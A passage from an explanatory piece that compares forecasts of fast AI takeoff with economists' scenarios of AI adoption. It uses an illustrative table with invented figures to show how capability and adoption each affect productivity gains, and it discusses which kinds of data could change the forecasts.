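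Part of the gap comes from the forecasts' different milestones. Replacing the researchers at one company requires an AI that can do a few kinds of work, for an employer with strong reasons to use it at once. Full automation also includes surgery, building work and jobs that customers or laws reserve for people. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still expect full automation to take another ten years. Forecasters who expect it to take only months assume that superhuman AI would remove the obstacles in the rest of the economy, for example by designing robots.

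Economists often model what AI can do separately from how widely people adopt it, as Anthropic's economic scenarios for 2030 do. Anthropic's economists approximated productivity gains by multiplying the share of work by the natural logarithm of the speed-up. Including a third factor, the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI, shows why both capability and adoption matter. The table multiplies the three, using invented figures.

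| | People use AI for 25% of the suitable work | People use AI for 60% of the suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| AI can double the speed of 20% of all work | 3.5% more output per hour | 8.3% |
| AI can triple the speed of 40% of all work | 11% | 26% |

A fast takeoff in the laboratories would move the economy from the top row to the bottom row. Without wider use, the gain would be 11%, less than half of what the same technology could deliver. Wider use without better models would produce a gain of 8.3%. The approximation becomes unreliable for very large changes and leaves out work that nobody does today, so it cannot describe the world Cotra has in mind.

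### What adoption data can change

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff give almost no weight to the share of businesses that use AI when they estimate when the takeoff will happen. Anthropic's researchers could become several times as productive even if the Census rate stayed at 25% throughout 2027. Adoption matters to these forecasters mainly because customers help pay for the chips, so a collapse in spending by the software companies at the top of Ramp's distribution would matter more than the survey answers of a million small firms. Only evidence from inside the labs could change their minds, such as the capabilities index returning to its old slope, or records showing that extra chips had produced most of the acceleration.

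Adoption is part of what Erdil's case and the economists' scenarios forecast. Firms' plans predict their use of AI about half a year ahead, and a few years of such data would narrow the range for 2030, but only for the kind of AI that firms can buy today. A hospital that needs a year to connect a chatbot to its records might adopt a more capable agent in a month if the agent can make the connection itself, or it might take just as long if privacy law causes the delay. The current rate of adoption doesn't show which will happen. Comparing how long similar firms took to adopt successive generations of AI would be more informative, because a shrinking delay would suggest that better models were removing the obstacles.
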